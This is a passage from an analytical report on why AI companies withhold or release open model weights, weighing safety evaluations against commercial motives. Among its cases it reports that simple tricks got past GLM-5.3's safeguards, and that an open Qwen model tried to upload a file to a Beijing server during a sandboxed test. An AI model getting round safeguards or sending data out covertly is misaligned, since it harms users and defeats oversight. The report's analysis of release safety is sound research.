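This is better evidence of a safety motive than most companies provide. Meta named the hazard, published a test result that supported the claim, and acted as its policy implied it should. The new policy was only a day old when Muse Spark launched, but if Meta thought the uplift was significant, it would have had trouble justifying a release under the 2025 rules too.

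The report also gives reason to doubt that withholding Muse Spark protected many people. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-source models on the main bottlenecks to making and using such weapons. The best of the three scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark. It scored 53.3 on chemical threats, against 66.7 for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. If those scores reflect real ability, people could already download a model with roughly the same biological knowledge. A company concerned only with marginal risk might have published Muse Spark, so either Meta was applying a stricter standard or safety was not its only reason for withholding the model.

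Meta certainly had commercial reasons to keep the model closed. Zuckerberg had spent billions rebuilding Meta's AI organisation, and Meta's shares rose 6% on the day of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the private API preview as a step towards competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Publishing the weights would have let other hosts compete for those customers.

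The December report is the best evidence for the commercial explanation, because it described a plan for Meta's future models in general before Meta had finished Muse Spark. Meta spent nine months building the model, so early test results could still have influenced the plan. But a biological warning about one model is a poor reason to close a whole product line in advance. Meta probably took the hazard seriously, but it would probably have kept Muse Spark closed anyway.

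### Which thresholds did the later models cross?

In June, Meta released a version called Muse Spark Contemplating in its chatbot. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives much the same result. Meta could not rule out that the model would pose "high" chemical and biological risks without safeguards, and it relied on the protections it had built for the original model.

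Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company kept the "high" rating for chemical and biological risks and reported that it could no longer rule out "high" for cybersecurity. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the model's success rate on a single attempt had risen from 65.4% to 92.9% in about three months. On CyberGym, it had risen from 43.5% to 59.0%.

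Muse Spark 1.1 was still well behind the best closed models at realistic attacks. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26.0%. On a test of building exploits, it scored 0.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 14.8%. Meta would not rule out "high" on these results, which suggests that the cyber threshold had become fairly sensitive.

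Meta still released the model, and for the first time made it generally available to outside developers through an API. It added safeguards for that service and again judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". It rated none of the three models "critical". Meta has therefore repeatedly reported crossing a threshold, but each time it responded with a hosted release and more safeguards. Only Wang, speaking to Bloomberg, presented the biological findings as a reason for keeping weights private.

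### The August promise

Meta changed its position on open weights again within weeks. On 10 August, Zuckerberg argued in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, for spreading advanced AI widely to keep power balanced. The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. ICTbusiness' *Meta CEO says superintelligence is essential for global economy* reports that Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark 1.2, designed it to run on people's own machines, and released it under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence.

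Publishing a small model while keeping the large one closed made sense whether the motive was safety or revenue. A small distilled model usually has less of its parent's ability, so it should be less dangerous, and it takes few paying customers from the parent.

In its second and more important announcement that day, Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, as reported in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* gave the timing as "in the coming weeks". A month earlier, Meta had been unable to rule out "high" risk in two fields for the previous version.

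Zuckerberg's explanation for releasing open models again had little to do with hazards. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as writing that Meta would resume releasing some open models now that "Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". He also thought restricting open-source AI would be a mistake. That account is hard to reconcile with Wang's. If Meta had stopped publishing models because of biological risk, having a new laboratory in operation would not be a reason to start again. Meta would need a safer model, better protection or evidence that the original worry was exaggerated.

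Competition explains the change more easily. According to Fortune, the essay presents Meta's open models as critical to challenging those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were getting close to the best American models. Meta had been the leading American publisher of weights. While it kept Muse Spark closed, developers who wanted a strong open model had good reason to choose a Chinese one.

### What did Meta do before publishing Muse Spark Open?

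Meta released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, a little over nine weeks after the promise. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it in the title as the model Meta had been running as a service, though Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) reports that Meta added safety training to version 1.2 so that the model would not depend on the protections of Meta's own services.

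Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company tested the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". According to Meta, the results show strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. The announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report soon. It does not give the model's rating before safeguards or say whether the added safety training survived an attempt to remove it.

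Those two facts would show whether the release was consistent with the April policy. Muse Spark 1.1 was "high" for biology before safeguards, and version 1.2 was more advanced. An open version of 1.2 still passed, even though Meta could no longer monitor or ban its users. This could have happened in several ways, with very different implications.

The most reassuring explanation is that Meta learned more about the danger. A "high" rating can mean only that the company couldn't rule out a risk. More realistic tests, such as studies in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the AI, might have ruled it out later without any change to the model. Meta might also have made the safety training unusually hard to remove. That would be a considerable technical achievement, and Meta would have strong reason to publish the evidence.

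Less reassuringly, Meta may have counted refusals as a safeguard even though anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Its emphasis on "strong safeguards" would fit this, and so would its decision to add safety training rather than, say, remove biological knowledge. Meta even gave developers tools to retrain the model through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The tools have legitimate uses, and an attacker could have found similar ones elsewhere, so providing them added little risk. But it would be odd to offer them while relying on nobody retraining the model.

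The standard may also have changed. Meta tested Muse Spark Open under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, whereas it had tested versions 1.0 and 1.1 under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. If Meta changed the thresholds along with the name, the model may have passed a test that it would have failed in July.

Or Meta may have decided that the release would make little difference. For hacking, this is quite convincing, because criminals could probably already download better models. GLM-5.3's weights were already public, and Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 84.5% for it, far above the 59.0% of Muse Spark 1.1. The two companies may have run the test differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Riley reports that in Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

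The argument is weaker for biology. In Meta's April comparison, one open-source model performed about as well as the original Muse Spark, but Meta had improved its own model since then. For instance, on a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, Muse Spark's score rose from 54.1 in version 1.0 to 63.2 in version 1.1. Biology is also the area where a wrong decision could do the most harm, and the one Wang had identified as the problem.

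The licence shows that Meta had thought about revenue. Developers can use the model in their own software for free, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in a 12-month period. That clause gives Meta some protection against the large cloud companies that would otherwise profit most from a free model. The licence also forbids use in the military and critical infrastructure. This ban may deter a law-abiding firm, but it can't stop an anonymous person who has a copy of the weights.

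### Muse Wonder and the one-generation rule

Muse Spark Open was no longer Meta's best model when Meta published it. Three days earlier, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) had reported Meta's claim that a new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude. Meta had not yet said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) then reported that Meta would not publish them for the time being. The EU's exemption for open-source AI happens to reward this division between open and closed models.

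*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Wang said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. The security reason could well be sincere. If Muse Wonder really is as capable as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it should be considerably better at hacking and biology than Muse Spark 1.2. But Meta had provided no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders could not check how capable or dangerous it was. The performance reason is not a safety concern. Kitson contrasts Wang's remarks with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

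Wang's rule differs from a capability threshold because "most advanced" describes a model's place in Meta's product range, not what the model can do. Zuckerberg's promise in August to open Muse Spark 1.2 conflicted with the rule because it was then Meta's most advanced model on the market. By October Muse Wonder was the most advanced, which removed the conflict without version 1.2 having to become any safer.

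A commercial strategy would naturally produce this pattern. Meta sells its newest model and gives away the previous one, once it can no longer charge as much for it, to attract developers and compete with Chinese companies. Safety concerns could also produce the pattern if Meta used the months before each open release for testing and further training, as it did to some extent with Muse Spark Open. The two motives lead to different decisions only when an old model is still dangerous.

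That will be the situation when Meta replaces Muse Wonder. If Meta follows Wang's rule, it can publish Wonder's weights as soon as a better model is ready, and people who download its models will be about one product generation behind, however hazardous the models become. The delay for Muse Spark 1.2 was a little over two months. If Meta instead follows the thresholds it wrote in April, it will keep Wonder closed until it can show that a copy retrained by an attacker would not substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

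## Why do Chinese companies publish their weights, and when do they stop?

Chinese companies publish weights because it brings them customers, reach and reputation that they would struggle to get by selling access alone. They have reason to stop when selling access becomes worth more than these benefits. Alibaba has reversed its policy twice. It kept its best Qwen models closed from September 2025, published one in August 2026 and kept the next one closed in November. It did not cite a dangerous test result as a reason for keeping these models closed.

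### Alibaba gives away models and sells computing

Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, so it earns money when other companies rent its computers. Large models need a lot of computing, and Alibaba hopes that companies building software on its free Qwen models will rent it from Alibaba Cloud, which also sells business software and support for Qwen. Stanford HAI gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship language model. That choice may bring Alibaba cloud customers from across South-East Asia.

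Alibaba used similar terms in August 2026, when it wrote that Qwen's open-source strategy was "turning ecosystem adoption into cloud monetization opportunities". It counted more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivative models (versions that other people have adapted). Downloads are a poor measure of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same model many times.

The revenue figures are more reliable. Alibaba (2026) reported that its cloud revenue from outside customers grew 45% in the quarter to June. On the earnings call, the company said its AI products were bringing in more than 49.5 billion yuan (about $7.3 billion) a year, and that this revenue had at least doubled year on year for twelve quarters in a row (StatementDog, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*).

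It's hard to tell how much of this growth Alibaba owes to open weights, because closed models also bring in AI revenue. Alibaba's best model was closed throughout that quarter, so publishing it can't explain the growth, though the smaller open models may have attracted customers.

### Moonshot borrows other companies' chips

Moonshot AI doesn't have a large cloud business. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Such a shortage is hard to fix because American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026).

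Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained to Krywko how publishing weights can benefit Moonshot. Once the weights are public, hosting companies can run Kimi K3 on hardware they have already bought. Moonshot may earn nothing directly from those companies' customers, but it could not have served most of them anyway. More developers learn to use Kimi and build products on it, and some may later pay for Moonshot's API or subscriptions.

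This argument depends on Moonshot being short of chips. If it had plenty, a customer who went to another host would often be a lost sale. Looser export controls could therefore give Moonshot a commercial reason to close its models, although they would also help it train better ones.

DeepSeek seems to have a similar problem. In *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, Lv (2026) calls computing power a weakness of such start-ups. Lv also quotes a notice in which the open-source project OpenCode attributed a shortage of DeepSeek V4 Flash capacity to unprecedented traffic.

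### DeepSeek gains talent and outside help

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which also funded it, so it had less need than most start-ups to earn money from its models quickly. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage because competitors catch up, and that DeepSeek's lasting asset was its staff and what they had learned. He said the company lost little by publishing, and that engineers found it rewarding when others built on their work. He described open source as more a matter of culture than of business, and thought it made the company attractive to talented people.

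Stanford HAI notes that researchers at Chinese laboratories see open releases as a way to gain credibility abroad. That credibility helps little-known companies most. DeepSeek was little known before it released V3 and R1, but it no longer is.

Open weights also let outsiders improve a model or find its shortcomings. At least 72 Chinese local government agencies had integrated versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, according to a report that Stanford HAI cites. Chinese state media reported that local technical partners fine-tuned these systems and sent feedback to DeepSeek.

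Competitors benefit from open work too. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. In *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, Park (2026) sees a resemblance between part of Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max and Engram, a DeepSeek method that enlarges a model's capacity by looking up short sequences of tokens. Alibaba did not cite Engram or publish enough detail to establish a connection. Still, a company can learn from its rivals' open work while keeping its own best model closed, which weakens the case for being open in order to get outside help.

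### Foreign customers can avoid a Chinese service

A European bank may refuse to send confidential documents to a Chinese company's servers, however good or cheap the service is. If the weights are public, the bank can run the model on its own machines or pay a host it trusts. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that customers can choose a host that retains none of their data. Publishing weights may be the only way for a newcomer with no reputation abroad to reach some customers.

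Stanford HAI reports that models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for models from American developers. These figures don't show why people chose the models, but low cost was probably at least as important as privacy.

Publishing weights doesn't remove all distrust either. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A customer who runs the model privately can at least cut off its internet access, whereas using Alibaba's hosted service requires sending data to Alibaba.

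### Why a company might close its models

Rival hosts did not pay to train a published model, so they can charge little more than it costs to run. This is a small problem for a developer that mainly rents out computers, but a bigger one once the developer also wants to sell access to its models.

Alibaba has been moving in that direction. In March 2026 it described its "Model-as-a-Service" platform, which charges customers to use models that Alibaba hosts, as a new engine of growth for its cloud business. That spring it launched three models within three days and published the weights of none. The newsletter AI Central reported that Alibaba would continue to offer open models in "developer-friendly sizes" while reserving the most capable ones for paying customers. This policy is openly commercial and is framed in terms of size rather than danger.

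Larger models also cost more to train. Alibaba's largest open model had 235 billion parameters in April 2025 and 2.4 trillion in August 2026. The number of parameters used for each token, a better guide to training cost, rose from 22 billion to 95 billion, so training on the same amount of text would take about four times as much computation. Moonshot's flagship grew from 1 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion in a year. A start-up has to recover such costs from customers or persuade investors to keep paying them.

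Large size also favours publishing, because few companies can run a model with trillions of parameters themselves. Most will buy access from the developer or another host, so the developer mainly has to worry about rival hosts, which a licence can restrict.

Chinese companies have changed their licences with the market. In 2024 Alibaba limited some Qwen2.5 models to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3, according to Stanford HAI. Both companies adopted very permissive licences in 2025 for Qwen3 and R1. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 was nearly as permissive, but it required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model.

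Alibaba went further with Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. It copied those thresholds for giving credit and also required some companies to get a separate licence. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, this applies to companies that sell the model as a service or build certain AI work assistants on it, if their total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. Internal use is exempt. Alibaba can thus publish the weights and still demand payment from the hosts most likely to take its customers, much as Meta later did with Muse Spark Open, but this doesn't make publishing safer.

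There is little evidence that investors push companies towards closed models. Stanford HAI noted in December 2025 that Z.ai planned to list its shares. Moonshot was also pushing towards a listing when it launched Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report that Krywko cites, but it published the model's weights. A company preparing to list wants to show investors growing revenue, which favours selling access, and rapid adoption, which favours publishing.

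Alibaba's shareholders did not punish it for opening its flagship either. Its shares surged on the day it launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release the weights (Gulf Times, *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet*, 2026). Meta's shares had also risen when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, so investors may just like strong new models, though two trading days are very little evidence.

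### Which Qwen flagships did Alibaba close?

In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced Qwen3-Max with instructions for using it through an API (Qwen, 2025). The Decoder confirmed that the model was not open source. Alibaba had offered its Max models only as a service since January 2025, while publishing the weights of smaller ones.

| Model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
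| Qwen3.5, first two models | February 2026 | One open, with 397 billion parameters; one closed |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring 2026 | Closed, though Alibaba published smaller Qwen3.6 models |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | Text-only version published on 13 August |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed; Alibaba promised smaller open models |

Qwen3.5 was a partial exception to the closures. Qwen lists the 397-billion-parameter model among its published models, but Alibaba kept the other launch model proprietary (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.5*). By May the company was again selling its best model only through an API. VentureBeat compared Qwen3.7-Max's price with its rivals' prices and concluded that Alibaba wanted to win business customers from expensive American models.

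Then Alibaba changed course. In its launch announcement for Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba (2026) promised to publish the weights the following week, but gave no reason for opening a Max model for the first time. The published version could not process images or video, so customers who wanted that still had to use the hosted model.

Competition is the most likely reason. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns producing the strongest open-weight model. Alibaba made its promise one week after Moonshot published Kimi K3, which scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Qwen3.8-Max. Lv thinks Alibaba put influence over AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks) ahead of profits from a closed API. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, announced an open release in the same week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

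The change lasted only one flagship generation. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported in November that Qwen4-Max was not open-weight and that smaller versions would be available soon. Alibaba did not announce their sizes or a release date, and Park found that its launch post did not mention publishing the Max model later.

Alibaba may be keeping Qwen4-Max closed to protect its design. It based Qwen3.8-Max on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which it had already published in February. For Qwen4-Max, it redesigned three parts of the architecture, which competitors could study if the weights were published. But if the smaller Qwen4 models share the new design, keeping Qwen4-Max closed will protect that design only until those models come out.

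Alibaba's prices give little support to another possible motive for withholding weights, the desire to charge more. It charged $7.50 per million output tokens for Qwen3.7-Max, $6 for Qwen3.8-Max and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max, so the price fell by a quarter when the company returned to a closed flagship with Qwen4-Max. Alibaba also reported that Qwen4-Max cost 62% less per task on an internal test, so lower running costs may explain the cut. Competition from open models may also have contributed, since the developer of a closed model has little power over prices if customers can switch to a good open one.

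### Did any of these closures follow a safety finding?

There is no evidence that safety concerns determined which models Alibaba published. Its stated rule for its open models was about convenient sizes. It named no hazard that prevented it from publishing Qwen3-Max or Qwen3.7-Max, and no test result that made Qwen3.8-Max safe enough to publish. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba had not yet published a model card or technical report for that model when it released the weights.

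Qwen4-Max is the most plausible candidate for a model withheld over safety, because Alibaba did discuss safety at the launch. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve the model's cyberattack skills, kept data for defensive work such as fixing software flaws, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Alibaba presented these measures as improvements to the model and did not say that the remaining danger was too great for an open release.

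The removal of attack data makes it slightly less likely that Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max for safety reasons. People who download a model can remove its refusals more easily than they can fill gaps in its knowledge, so in at least this respect Qwen4-Max was safer to publish than its predecessor. However, Qwen4-Max may be more dangerous overall because it is more capable, and Alibaba could have found a problem that it didn't disclose. Alibaba's promise to release smaller open models would be more informative if it were conditional on those models passing a safety test.

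Z.ai is a better example of caution, since it cited safety when it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3. But the delay had the same commercial effect as those at Moonshot and Alibaba, which each waited about ten days between launching a flagship model and publishing its weights. During such a delay, only the developer can sell access to the model.

### How profit changes the lag

Withholding weights for commercial reasons can lengthen the lag between closed and downloadable models as much as withholding them for safety. If Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all withheld their best models next year to earn more revenue from them, downloadable models would fall further behind, and defenders would gain time even if none of the companies had tested for danger.

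Alibaba's decision to withhold some models' weights probably had little effect by itself. In May it launched its flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, and reserved it for paying customers. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which scored 51, in June. If the two scores are comparable, Alibaba delayed open weights at that level of general ability by about a month. In August Alibaba itself published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, a "developer-friendly" model that scored 52 and can run on a consumer's computer.

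A rule based on size can therefore delay the public release of a capability but won't prevent it, because small models improve too. A safety threshold would apply to models of any size. If Alibaba had judged Qwen3.7-Max too dangerous to publish, it should have applied the same test to Qwen3.8-27B.

Commercial closures are also hard to sustain across a whole industry, because when several companies close their models, the next one to publish a strong model attracts more attention and more developers to build on it. Moonshot and Z.ai benefited from Alibaba's absence, and their success probably drew Alibaba back. Rising costs could outweigh this incentive if they forced every company to charge for access at once. But companies that collect enough in licence fees from large hosts can cover more of their costs and keep publishing.

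## What have developers done short of withholding a model?

Developers who worried about a model have usually published it anyway, after a delay, a round of tests or a change to its training. OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. In 2025 it postponed gpt-oss for about three weeks while it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. The recent delays have lasted about two weeks, which adds little to a lag of several months. Filtering training data could add more, because it changes what people can download, but it has worked much better for biology than for hacking.

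### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company said it was withholding the full model because of concerns about "malicious applications", and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

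OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. The larger ones wrote coherent text more reliably, so it published the smallest first.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement and a research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model contract for sharing unpublished models |
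| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

In the meantime, four research groups studied the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could produce propaganda for them. OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code or working tools. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted most of the discussion. They acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe.

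Other groups replicated GPT-2 without OpenAI's weights. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them, though none had published a model as large as the full version. Some groups were deliberately cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their model, GROVER, and a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, dropped a plan to publish a replica after talking to other researchers. But students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce the results.

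OpenAI's delay therefore kept a model of this size from the public for at least six months, and perhaps a little longer, which is a respectable result for voluntary restraint. But it depended on every capable group holding back, and a few students were able to end it.

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported with some amusement. Others had already released larger language models, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector correctly identified about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too inaccurate to rely on alone.

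The Cornell results also made OpenAI more willing to publish. On a ten-point scale of credibility, readers gave the full model 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had published in August. The previous increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, had been more than three times as large. Comparing each version only with the last one makes every increase look modest, so a developer that decides this way may never see one large enough to make it stop. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plans, but it still published the full model after the Middlebury centre reported that extremists could adapt it.

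During the nine months that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the misuse it feared did not appear in the places it could watch. That is weak evidence of a false alarm, because only the smaller versions were public for most of that time. OpenAI also lost little by waiting, since it was a research organisation with no product built on GPT-2 and no customers leaving for a competitor.

### Eleven days for Kimi K3

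Developers now usually stage a release by offering the full-sized model as a service first. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

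Moonshot's planned delays have been about as long as Stability AI's accidental one. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of the model's hacking ability, which they judged to be well behind that of the best closed models. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated network.

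Moonshot published the weights four days later, on the date it had promised at launch. The assessment gave it little reason not to, because K3 was not close to the most dangerous models available. The episode therefore doesn't show what Moonshot would have done after a bad result, when it would have had four days to read the findings and decide whether to break a public promise.

The 11-day delay probably helped testers more than defenders, because anyone with a subscription could already use K3, and its safeguards permitted exploit work. Moonshot could at least have banned abusive customers.

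Moonshot repeated the pattern with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The service opened on 23 October, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported early on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, so Moonshot met its deadline or missed it by hours.

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 was barely longer, but it was more clearly linked to a test result. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It let its announced release date pass and published the weights on 28 August. In the model card, Z.ai reported that the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. On ExploitBench, which tests whether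 a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that Z.ai was, to their knowledge, the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify delaying weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI is not neutral, since it wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, but the claim is plausible.

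It is less clear what the two weeks accomplished. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is included in the weights, and simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests. Fasano and colleagues report that the same tricks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The vetted partners may have found and fixed some flaws in their own software, which would be the delay's most useful result, but two weeks is only about a tenth of a four-month lag.

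### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, a few days before their planned launch, to allow for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He gave no new date, so OpenAI, unlike Moonshot, could have extended the delay after a bad result without missing a deadline. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August.

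*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment. The researchers assumed that a capable attacker would retrain gpt-oss, so they did it first and called the method malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to stop refusing requests and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. To build these capabilities, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The biology tasks concerned creating biological threats, and the model could browse the web. In hacking, it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text.

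In OpenAI's tests, the retrained gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, one of the company's strongest closed models at the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek. They found that releasing it might slightly increase the biological ability available to people who download models, but would not advance it substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

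Checking a model against the "High" level tests whether it is dangerous, while checking it against DeepSeek's models tests only its marginal risk. Since gpt-oss passed both tests, its release doesn't show which one OpenAI would follow if a model passed only one.

CAISI's results suggest that gpt-oss somewhat advanced the hacking ability of open-weight models, even without malicious retraining. It scored 42.2% on CVE-Bench and 49.5% on Cybench, compared with 36.0% and 35.5% for DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025. On Cybench it also beat Claude Opus 4, a closed model, which scored 46.9%. CAISI's comparison leaves out some open-weight models from summer 2025, so the advance may have been smaller.

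Scores also don't measure how easily people can use a model. The larger gpt-oss runs on a single high-end graphics processor, while R1-0528 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several. Even if the two were equally good at hacking, more people would be able to hack with gpt-oss.

A worst-case test also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Wallace and colleagues could measure only what OpenAI's methods drew out of gpt-oss in 2025, and later methods may draw out more. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes gains to fine-tuning, so if Z.ai had run a worst-case test on GLM-5.2 with its earlier methods, it might have badly underestimated what those weights could become two months later. Still, malicious fine-tuning is the most informative test a developer can run before publishing a model's weights.

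In October 2025, OpenAI also published the weights of its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content under a policy that the user writes. They added little new risk because gpt-oss was already public. Releasing a much stronger general model would be harder to justify. In July 2025, less than three weeks before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as having "High" capability in biology. An open-weight model with the same capability would fail the fixed part of the test that gpt-oss passed.

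### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, with much more reinforcement learning. As this training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) describes how Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

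Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts with an in-house test. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to build an attack that runs code of its choosing, with the software's usual defences switched on. Moonshot also tested a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results for both versions and two other models.

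| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
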